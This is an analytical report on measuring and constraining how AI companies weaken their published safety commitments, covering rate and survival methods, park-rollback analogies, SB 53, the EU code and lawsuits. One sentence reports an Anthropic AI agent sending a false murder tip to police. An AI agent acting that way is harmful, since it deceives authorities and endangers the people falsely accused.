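| Direction | Less demanding | Less demanding |
| What changed | Threshold | Start date |
| Announced | Partly | Yes |
| Severity | Medium | High |
| Status | In force since 22 September 2025; not reversed in version 3.1 | Proposed November 2025; approved 29 June 2026; in force 27 July 2026; not reversed |
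| Offset | None stated | None stated |
| Stated reason | To identify the threats that need the strictest governance | Technical standards were not ready |
| Proximate cause | Unknown (evidence for the stated reason: C) | Missing standards (B) |
| Nearby event | Gemini 3 Pro, about two months later | Old start date, six days after the amendment took effect |
| Evidence | Files with hashes beginning f82534b and 87ebf40; announcement by Flynn and colleagues | Original Act and amending regulation in the Official Journal |
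| Issuer's reply | None yet | None yet |

The DeepMind record is hard to code. Zhu classes the change as a weakening because the threshold lost its number. But the number was introduced by "e.g.", and Zhu's own rules treat anything after "e.g." as an illustration that can be deleted without making a material change. The better reason to record a narrowing is that the threshold no longer includes the word "can", so ability alone no longer meets it. The new baseline, "historical rates", is ambiguous. It could include the rapid progress of 2025, which would make the threshold harder to reach, or slower years before 2020, which would make it easier.

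Flynn and colleagues wrote that DeepMind had "sharpened" its definitions, without saying that any had become narrower, so the change is only partly announced. They also announced that safety-case reviews would now cover large internal deployments of models that reach the more advanced research thresholds. DeepMind did not present this as compensation, so it is recorded separately as a strengthening, not as an offset.

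For the EU record, coders mainly have to decide whether a duty can be weakened before it applies. It can if the law had already set the date, because companies then had a legal duty to be ready by that date. New York's RAISE Act is a less clear case, because the governor signed it only after legislators had agreed to amend it. The proximate cause in the EU record is also open to challenge, because the final EU law no longer ties the start date to the standards.

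### From counts to rates

A count of weakenings means little without the number of commitments that could have been weakened and how long they were in force. The natural unit is the commitment-year, or one commitment in force for one year. Suppose company A has 60 commitments in force for two years and weakens 12, while company B has 10 in force for one year and weakens 4. Company A weakened more commitments, but its rate is 0.1 weakenings per commitment-year, compared with 0.4 for company B.

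Company A: 12 ÷ (60 × 2) = 0.10 weakenings per commitment-year

Company B: 4 ÷ (10 × 1) = 0.40 weakenings per commitment-year

Company A has weakened three times as many commitments, but at a quarter of the rate.

Zhu's counts are enough to calculate how often DeepMind weakened its commitments. Version 2.0 contained 33 commitments and lasted 230 days, and version 3.0 contained 39 and lasted 207 days, for a total of about 43 commitment-years. DeepMind weakened 17 commitments in the first revision and 6 in the second, a rate of 0.54 per commitment-year. This rate is inflated because the calculation stops on the day of a revision. DeepMind had published no further version by the end of July 2026, and including the months up to then lowers the rate to about 0.4.

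Those 23 weakenings came from only two decisions, so the tracker should always publish the number of decisions alongside the number of changes. Analysts should treat each revision as one observation when they estimate the uncertainty in a rate.

### How long commitments last

A survival curve shows the share of commitments that remain unweakened at each age, so unlike a rate, it shows whether commitments are weakened early or late. It can also include new commitments whose outcomes are still unknown.

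In another invented example, company C published 40 commitments, then weakened 10 of them after eight months and 6 more after twenty months. Company D published 20 commitments only twelve months ago and has weakened none.

| Months since publication | Unweakened commitments under observation | Weakened at this point | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| 8 | 60 | 10 | 50 ÷ 60 = 83% |
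| 20 | 30 | 6 | 83% × (24 ÷ 30) = 67% |

Company D's commitments count towards the first drop but not the second, because nobody has yet observed them at twenty months. A simple tally would give a survival rate of 73 per cent, or 44 of the 60 commitments. That is too optimistic, since it assumes that company D will change nothing for another eight months.

Real curves would fall in large steps. DeepMind weakened 17 of its 33 commitments on one day in September 2025, so its curve for version 2.0 would drop from 100 to 48 per cent.

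### Testing possible causes

To test whether launches, rivals or elections make weakenings more likely, analysts need a model in which conditions change from day to day. A hazard model estimates the chance that something happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. Here the event is a revision that weakens at least one commitment:

hᵢ(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁Lᵢ + β₂Rᵢ + β₃G + uᵢ)

Here hᵢ(t) is company i's daily chance of such a revision t days after its last one, and h₀(t) is the usual chance at that point. L is 1 if the company is within two weeks of launching a major model and 0 otherwise. R is 1 in the month after a rival releases a stronger model, G is 1 in the six months after a new government takes office, and u is the company's own tendency to revise. If β₁ were 0.7, a nearby launch would roughly double the daily chance, because exp(0.7) is about 2. Analysts must fix these time windows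 before they look at the data, or they could adjust them until a pattern appeared.

This model can explain when companies revise their policies but not which commitments they choose to weaken. For that, analysts can compare the commitments within each revision:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = aᵣ + γB

Here p is the chance that the company weakens a particular commitment in revision r. B is 1 if the commitment was close to constraining a product, and aᵣ accounts for everything that affected the whole revision, such as the company's leaders or the political climate. A positive γ would mean that companies selectively weaken the commitments that are close to constraining a product. The coders who judge B must not see the new text, because if they knew that a company had dropped a commitment, they could easily believe that it had been a burden.

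### What a dozen companies can prove

Zhu found 19 revisions by seven companies in almost three years, and some may not have weakened anything. A rough rule in statistics is to have about ten events for each factor in a hazard model. By that rule, the data could support one or two factors, but the formula above has three.

Even a simple test of whether revisions cluster around launches would detect only a strong pattern. If there were a launch every 60 days, about 9 of 19 randomly timed revisions would fall within two weeks of one. At least 14 would have to fall that close for the probability of getting so many by chance to be below 5 per cent.

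Some factors vary too little to test. The United States has changed president once since the first safety framework appeared, so an estimate of β₃ for American companies would compare the months after January 2025 with the months before it. Anything else that happened in early 2025, including the deadline for the Seoul frameworks, would look like an effect of the new government. A rival's release raises a similar problem, because it affects every other company on the same day.

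The comparison within revisions has more data, since Zhu's twelve traced revisions include more than 500 existing commitments, 230 of which companies weakened. But the analysis would still cover only seven companies, and a positive result could reflect learning as well as commercial pressure. More data won't necessarily solve these problems. Le Velly and colleagues had far more cases, and their preferred model still explained less than 6 per cent of the variation.

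A tracker could reliably describe what happened to each commitment and could detect very large effects. For many years, though, it probably couldn't show whether commercial pressure causes commitments to be weakened.

### How the results could mislead

A company can't weaken a promise that never required anything. For example, DeepMind wrote in version 3.0 that it "may also consider disclosing information to other external organisations", which it could not breach whatever it did. If every commitment counts equally, a company can lower its rate of weakening by publishing many such sentences. Coders should record how binding each commitment is when it is published, and whether an outsider could check it. The tracker can then give a separate rate for firm, checkable commitments.

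Even a well-calculated rate of weakening can penalise the companies that promise most. A company that weakens 12 of its 60 firm commitments would rank below one that keeps all 5 of its own, even though the first company still has 48 at full strength. The tracker should not rank companies by this rate alone, because that would reward them for promising little. It should publish each rate beside the number of firm commitments still in force and the number the company has strengthened or fulfilled.

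Coders may also mistake an editorial correction for a weakened commitment. In version 3.0, DeepMind promised to update its framework at least once a year, and in version 3.1 Google promises only that it will be "reviewed" that often. The edit could let the company leave an outdated text in place for years, or it could simply have removed a contradiction. Both versions describe the yearly process as an assessment after which the company "may" make updates, which supports the second reading. The fairest treatment is to record the change with low severity, mark it as disputed and publish the overall rate both with and without disputed changes.

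Withdrawn documents are the hardest problem to fix afterwards. A tracker could record that Anthropic changed the risk tiers in its compliance framework in March 2026, but without the earlier versions it would have to leave the direction of the change blank. Coders shouldn't guess the direction from the changelog or treat the missing text as evidence of a weakening. Saving copies daily from the start would prevent this for documents the software can reach, but some companies publish through portals that require registration, and somebody would have to check those by hand.

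### The work involved

The first year's work could build on the collected documents, coding rules and software that Zhu has released, with the data and code under open licences. By Zhu's count, only six revisions up to July 2026 remain untraced.

Two part-time coders could manage the work of coding new revisions. Companies made ten of the 19 revisions in the first seven months of 2026, a pace of about 17 a year. Zhu's comparisons produced an average of 59 entries each, so a year's revisions would produce roughly 1,000. If two coders each spent ten minutes on every entry, the coding would take about 330 hours between them. Re-examining about a third of the entries, as Zhu had to, would add around 90 hours at fifteen minutes each. The total is about a quarter of one person's working year. The times per entry are guesses, but doubling them would bring the total to only about half a year.

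Explaining every judgement takes a lot of work. The assessment by Stelling and colleagues contains 100,000 words of reasoning for 780 scores. A tracker could reduce this work by requiring a written explanation only for material changes, which made up about two thirds of Zhu's entries.

Reading laws, corresponding with issuers, gathering evidence about why commitments changed, and maintaining the software would probably take more time than coding the frameworks. A team of two or three full-time staff seems reasonable, with a lawyer available for difficult statutes. The team also needs long-term funding, because each commitment's history is useful only while someone keeps it up to date.

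## What publicity and legal duties can do against weakening

If a public tracker shows that a company has weakened a promise, the company may simply accept the criticism. Exposure makes a difference only if a regulator, a court, the company's own board or somebody else then acts. Sometimes it produces a quick clarification. After the Midas Project reported that the White House pledges had disappeared from Anthropic's website, one of the company's founders said it still intended to honour them. It is harder to tell whether exposure has ever prevented a major weakening, because outsiders rarely see the revisions a company considers and abandons. Conservationists in Cambodia did see some proposed rollbacks in advance.

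### Two parks in Cambodia

Nuttall, Olsson and colleagues compared two neighbouring wildlife sanctuaries, Keo Seima and Snuol, in *Protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement in Cambodia*. Both sanctuaries faced the same national pressures. The government was leasing land to plantation companies and giving plots to landless families, and in 2012 it began a scheme called Order 01 that issued more than 600,000 individual land titles in two years. The law banned leases inside many protected areas but exempted "ecologically degraded" land, so clearing the forest could make a plot eligible for lease.

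| | Keo Seima | Snuol |
|---|---|---|
| Original area | 2,927 square kilometres | 750 square kilometres |
| Rollbacks, 2009–2018 | 12 | 25 |
| Share of area affected | 10.5% | 100% |
| Outcome | Still protected, with less than 1% of its land removed | Abolished in 2018 |

At Keo Seima, staff of the Wildlife Conservation Society, an American charity, shared offices with government staff and heard early about rollbacks under consideration. They had official boundary maps, recent data on forest cover, counts of rare species and records of patrols that had tried to stop illegal clearing. They used this evidence to show officials where a proposed lease or title broke the government's own rules, and the government granted fewer Order 01 titles as a result. Snuol had little money, no partner organisation and none of these data, so nobody could challenge rollbacks there effectively.

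A comparison of two parks can't show which of these advantages mattered most. Keo Seima also had a project that sold carbon credits, which gave the government and local people a financial reason to keep the forest. A different ministry managed it during those years, and several of the researchers had worked there. Six of its 12 rollbacks gave Indigenous communities title to their land, which can help conservation.

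Staff protected Keo Seima without relying on public exposure. Nuttall and colleagues found that neither park had a transparent legal process for rollbacks, but the staff heard about proposals from colleagues and took their evidence to officials who could still say no. People who track AI policies usually learn of a change only when the company publishes it, after the decision has been made.

### Safeguards proposed for parks

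Golden Kroner and colleagues recommend laws that would give the public that early warning. Governments would have to consult the public about a proposed rollback, show it on a map and study its environmental effects. They would first try to avoid the damage, then minimise it, then offset what remained by protecting land elsewhere. Legislators would debate the rollback separately from other business. Several parties would have to approve it, including a level of government at least as high as the one that created the park.

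The researchers did not test whether countries with such rules lose fewer parks, but some of these proposals would be easy to apply to AI. A company could publish a draft revision, explain how it would affect risk and wait a month before adopting it. Debating each change separately would also help. When Anthropic made 86 material changes in one rewrite, the loss of the pause commitment drew attention away from the rest.

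The approval rule would do less for company policies. A company creates its own safety framework, so approval "at the same level" means approval by the same company. The rule would restrain a company only if the company had given an outside body a veto. Offsets are also hard to judge, because nobody can say how many new reports would make up for removing a duty to pause.

### What the law requires when a company revises its policy

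California and the EU regulate revisions after companies have made them. The table draws on the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and on Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' safety chapter in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Large developers | Companies that sign |
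| Which revisions count | "Material" ones, which the law does not define | All updates |
| What the company must produce | The new framework and a justification | A changelog of how and why it changed, with a version number and date |
| Who receives it | The public | The EU's AI Office, without redactions |
| Deadline | 30 days after the change | Five business days after the company approves the update |
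| Review | At least yearly | At least every 12 months, or sooner if the framework may have become inadequate |
| Consent needed to weaken a commitment | None | None |

Under SB 53, a company could follow its new rules for almost a month before the public saw them. It does not have to list what changed or keep the old version online. It can redact text to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. A company that knowingly described a serious weakening as a clarification might break the law's ban on misleading statements.

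Signatories of the EU code disclose more to the regulator than to the public. They need to publish only a summary of their framework, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. One obstacle to weakening is the code's requirement that a framework remain "at least state-of-the-art". Samwald and colleagues define that as the forefront of research, governance and technology, so a signatory can't justify a poor framework merely by showing that its rivals' frameworks are equally poor. But a company whose framework exceeds the standard can still weaken it to that level.

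The maximum penalties differ greatly. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. An analysis for the California Legislature records that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. An earlier version before the California Assembly would also have required yearly outside audits from 2030. The enacted law only requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors and how much they were involved with each new model.

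According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that is $600 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026, and it can also demand documents, examine models and order corrective measures, as WSGR Data Advisor (2026) explains. The fines are for breaking the AI Act, not the voluntary code, but the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

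Neither penalty applies to weakening itself. A developer can loosen its framework and still meet California's revision duty if it publishes the new version on time and gives a reason. Zhu found that companies did not become more open about their changes after SB 53 took effect, but had only eight revisions to compare.

### Listing every change

Zhu argues that both sets of rules require the wrong document. A justification explains why a framework changed, and a changelog can satisfy the EU code with a vague line about a group of rules. Zhu would require developers to list each material change and its direction so that readers can check the list against the text. For Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision, one entry might read: "Safety cases: 'will be updated' becomes 'may be updated'. Less demanding."

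This would take little work, since even Anthropic's 86 changes would fill only a few pages. It also looks enforceable, because a company would only have to judge which changes are material and whether they strengthen or weaken its commitments, and Zhu's AI coders agreed closely on both.

A company could still comply in form alone. Zhu says a redline would satisfy the duty, but acknowledges that it does not show which changes are material or whether they strengthen or weaken the commitments. Requiring both a list and a redline would be better, because readers could check the redline for changes missing from the list. A company might also call a change immaterial, so the regulator would have to define the term and check some of the lists. The AI Office could start now, because it is entitled to both the old and the new text from every signatory.

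Even a perfect list of changes would not stop a company from weakening its policy. Meta openly dropped its ban on releasing high-risk models, and Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its pause commitment. A list would mainly discourage changes a company would be embarrassed to write down.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, some outside evaluators have had a view of AI companies more like the one conservation staff had at Keo Seima. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation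 works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Under these arrangements, evaluators could settle factual disputes that outsiders can't. During the argument over Deep Think, for example, an evaluator with enough access at Google could have checked which model was running and which tests the company had finished. Evaluators might also hear about a planned revision before the company adopts it.

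Anthropic likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but they have much less power than examiners do. A bank examiner represents a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices. METR works at Anthropic by agreement, and a company that grants access voluntarily can usually withdraw it. So far the agreements have changed who can see inside the two companies, but they are too recent to show whether a company will keep a commitment because an evaluator is watching.

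### Investigations and lawsuits

Consumer-protection law lets governments act against companies that mislead their customers, even where no AI law applies. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies, according to Axios. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

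Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) began filing coordinated suits on 14 October, according to *Defective Products* (Kampmark, 2026). The eight accuse OpenAI of harming children and deceiving adults (Phillips, 2026, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*). The Arizona Attorney General's Office stresses the alleged deception in the title of its announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. These cases concern what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT more than its policy on catastrophic risk.

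California's suit, filed on 16 November, comes closer to that subject. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing advanced AI without adequate safeguards (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). He also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and calls it a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

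A deception claim requires a misleading statement, so it could succeed against a company that advertises a safeguard it has dropped. It is of little use against a company that drops the safeguard openly and describes its new policy accurately. A public nuisance claim concerns harm to the public at large, and could in principle succeed against a company that had promised nothing. So far the inquiry and the lawsuits have produced allegations and demands for evidence, and the newest cases are only weeks old.

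Publicity about incidents has had a faster effect. After Anthropic revealed in October that one of its AI agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House ordered leading developers to disclose any similar incidents immediately and help the organisations affected. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) calls this the closest the Trump administration had come to imposing a requirement on AI companies. But the order concerned incidents and did not restore any commitment a company had weakened.

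### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock market listing, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral pause commitments, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). By 24 November, the Center had counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

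The statement did not prevent a record listing. Twelve days after the statement appeared, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model, but the timing alone can't show that the criticism caused the delay. The delay also did not restore the old commitment, since Anthropic still decides for itself when to resume.

### Whether companies will learn to promise less

The statement also illustrates the main objection to exposing weakened commitments. Critics faulted Anthropic partly for dropping a promise that some of its rivals had never made. Critics can measure a company against a precise commitment, and if circumstances change, the company must either keep a rule it now considers mistaken or face accusations of betrayal. It can avoid both problems by publishing only vague intentions. If executives notice this, their next policies will contain fewer numbers, deadlines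 and duties to stop.

Legal force strengthens that incentive. Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking any firm commitment in its framework, but a violation is hard to prove if the framework says only that the company "may consider" a step. Making promises difficult to withdraw would strengthen the incentive further. A careful lawyer would advise against making an ambitious promise that the company could never correct, and might advise against experimenting with new safeguards in public. Companies could then end up with policies that they follow fully but that require almost nothing of them.

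Some evidence supports this. The document Anthropic wrote for California contains less than its voluntary policy, and OpenAI also separated its legal framework from its fuller one. Microsoft relaxed its review schedule to match the legal interval. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with its legal framework, because the company designed the framework to be easy to pass.

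But companies have kept making new commitments. In the six revisions Zhu traced that were made after SB 53 took effect, companies weakened 117 commitments and added 121. Weakenings made up 72 per cent of the changes to existing commitments, compared with 78 per cent in the earlier revisions. Meta made nearly half of the additions, however, and counting additions does not show how much they require.

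Critics can reduce the incentive to weaken commitments by recording missing promises as prominently as broken ones. They can also treat an openly explained correction differently from a silent one. Neither practice would remove the legal advantage of vague wording.

### Common rules or flexible ones

A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of the benefit of promising less, because a company could not escape a duty by leaving it out of its own policy. It would also address Anthropic's complaint about rivals. Gallagher argues that the pause commitment failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, and that outside audits will not help if the standards lack substance. Her model is American accounting, where a nonprofit board of experts, supervised by a federal regulator, writes the rules that auditors apply, instead of the companies being audited.

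Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was not negligent, as the owner of a tiger does in many places. A developer could not reduce its liability by deleting a promise, because the claim would not be based on the promise. Kahn warns that strict liability might not work and could curtail the release of open-source models. It would also do little about a catastrophe whose damage the company could not pay for.

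One argument for flexibility is that AI changes quickly. Dean Ball, as Gallagher reports, considers it a strength that SB 53 does not prescribe what a framework must contain, because policymakers cannot yet define the best standards and technologists should lead. The history of biology tests supports his view. If a legislature had written the tests of 2023 into law, it might now be forcing companies to spend money on tests that almost every model passes. Another risk of common rules is that a government can weaken or delay them for every company at once.

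Some proposals combine the two approaches. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have suggested that governments define the outcomes they want and license private bodies to work out how to achieve them. These bodies would compete for business, so the government would have to stop them from attracting companies by being lenient. No such system exists yet. The EU code already has a milder version of the idea, under which a developer may use a different method if it can demonstrate equal or better safety.

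Ball's argument is strongest for thresholds and tests, which may need to change every few months, and much weaker for the procedure for changing them. Legislators could require a complete list of changes, a permanent archive of old versions and a month's notice before a weakening takes effect without having to predict anything about AI. An exception for emergencies could let a company fix a dangerous rule at once and explain the change afterwards. The notice period would give evaluators, regulators and staff a chance to object while the company could still change its mind, as the conservation staff at Keo Seima were able to do.
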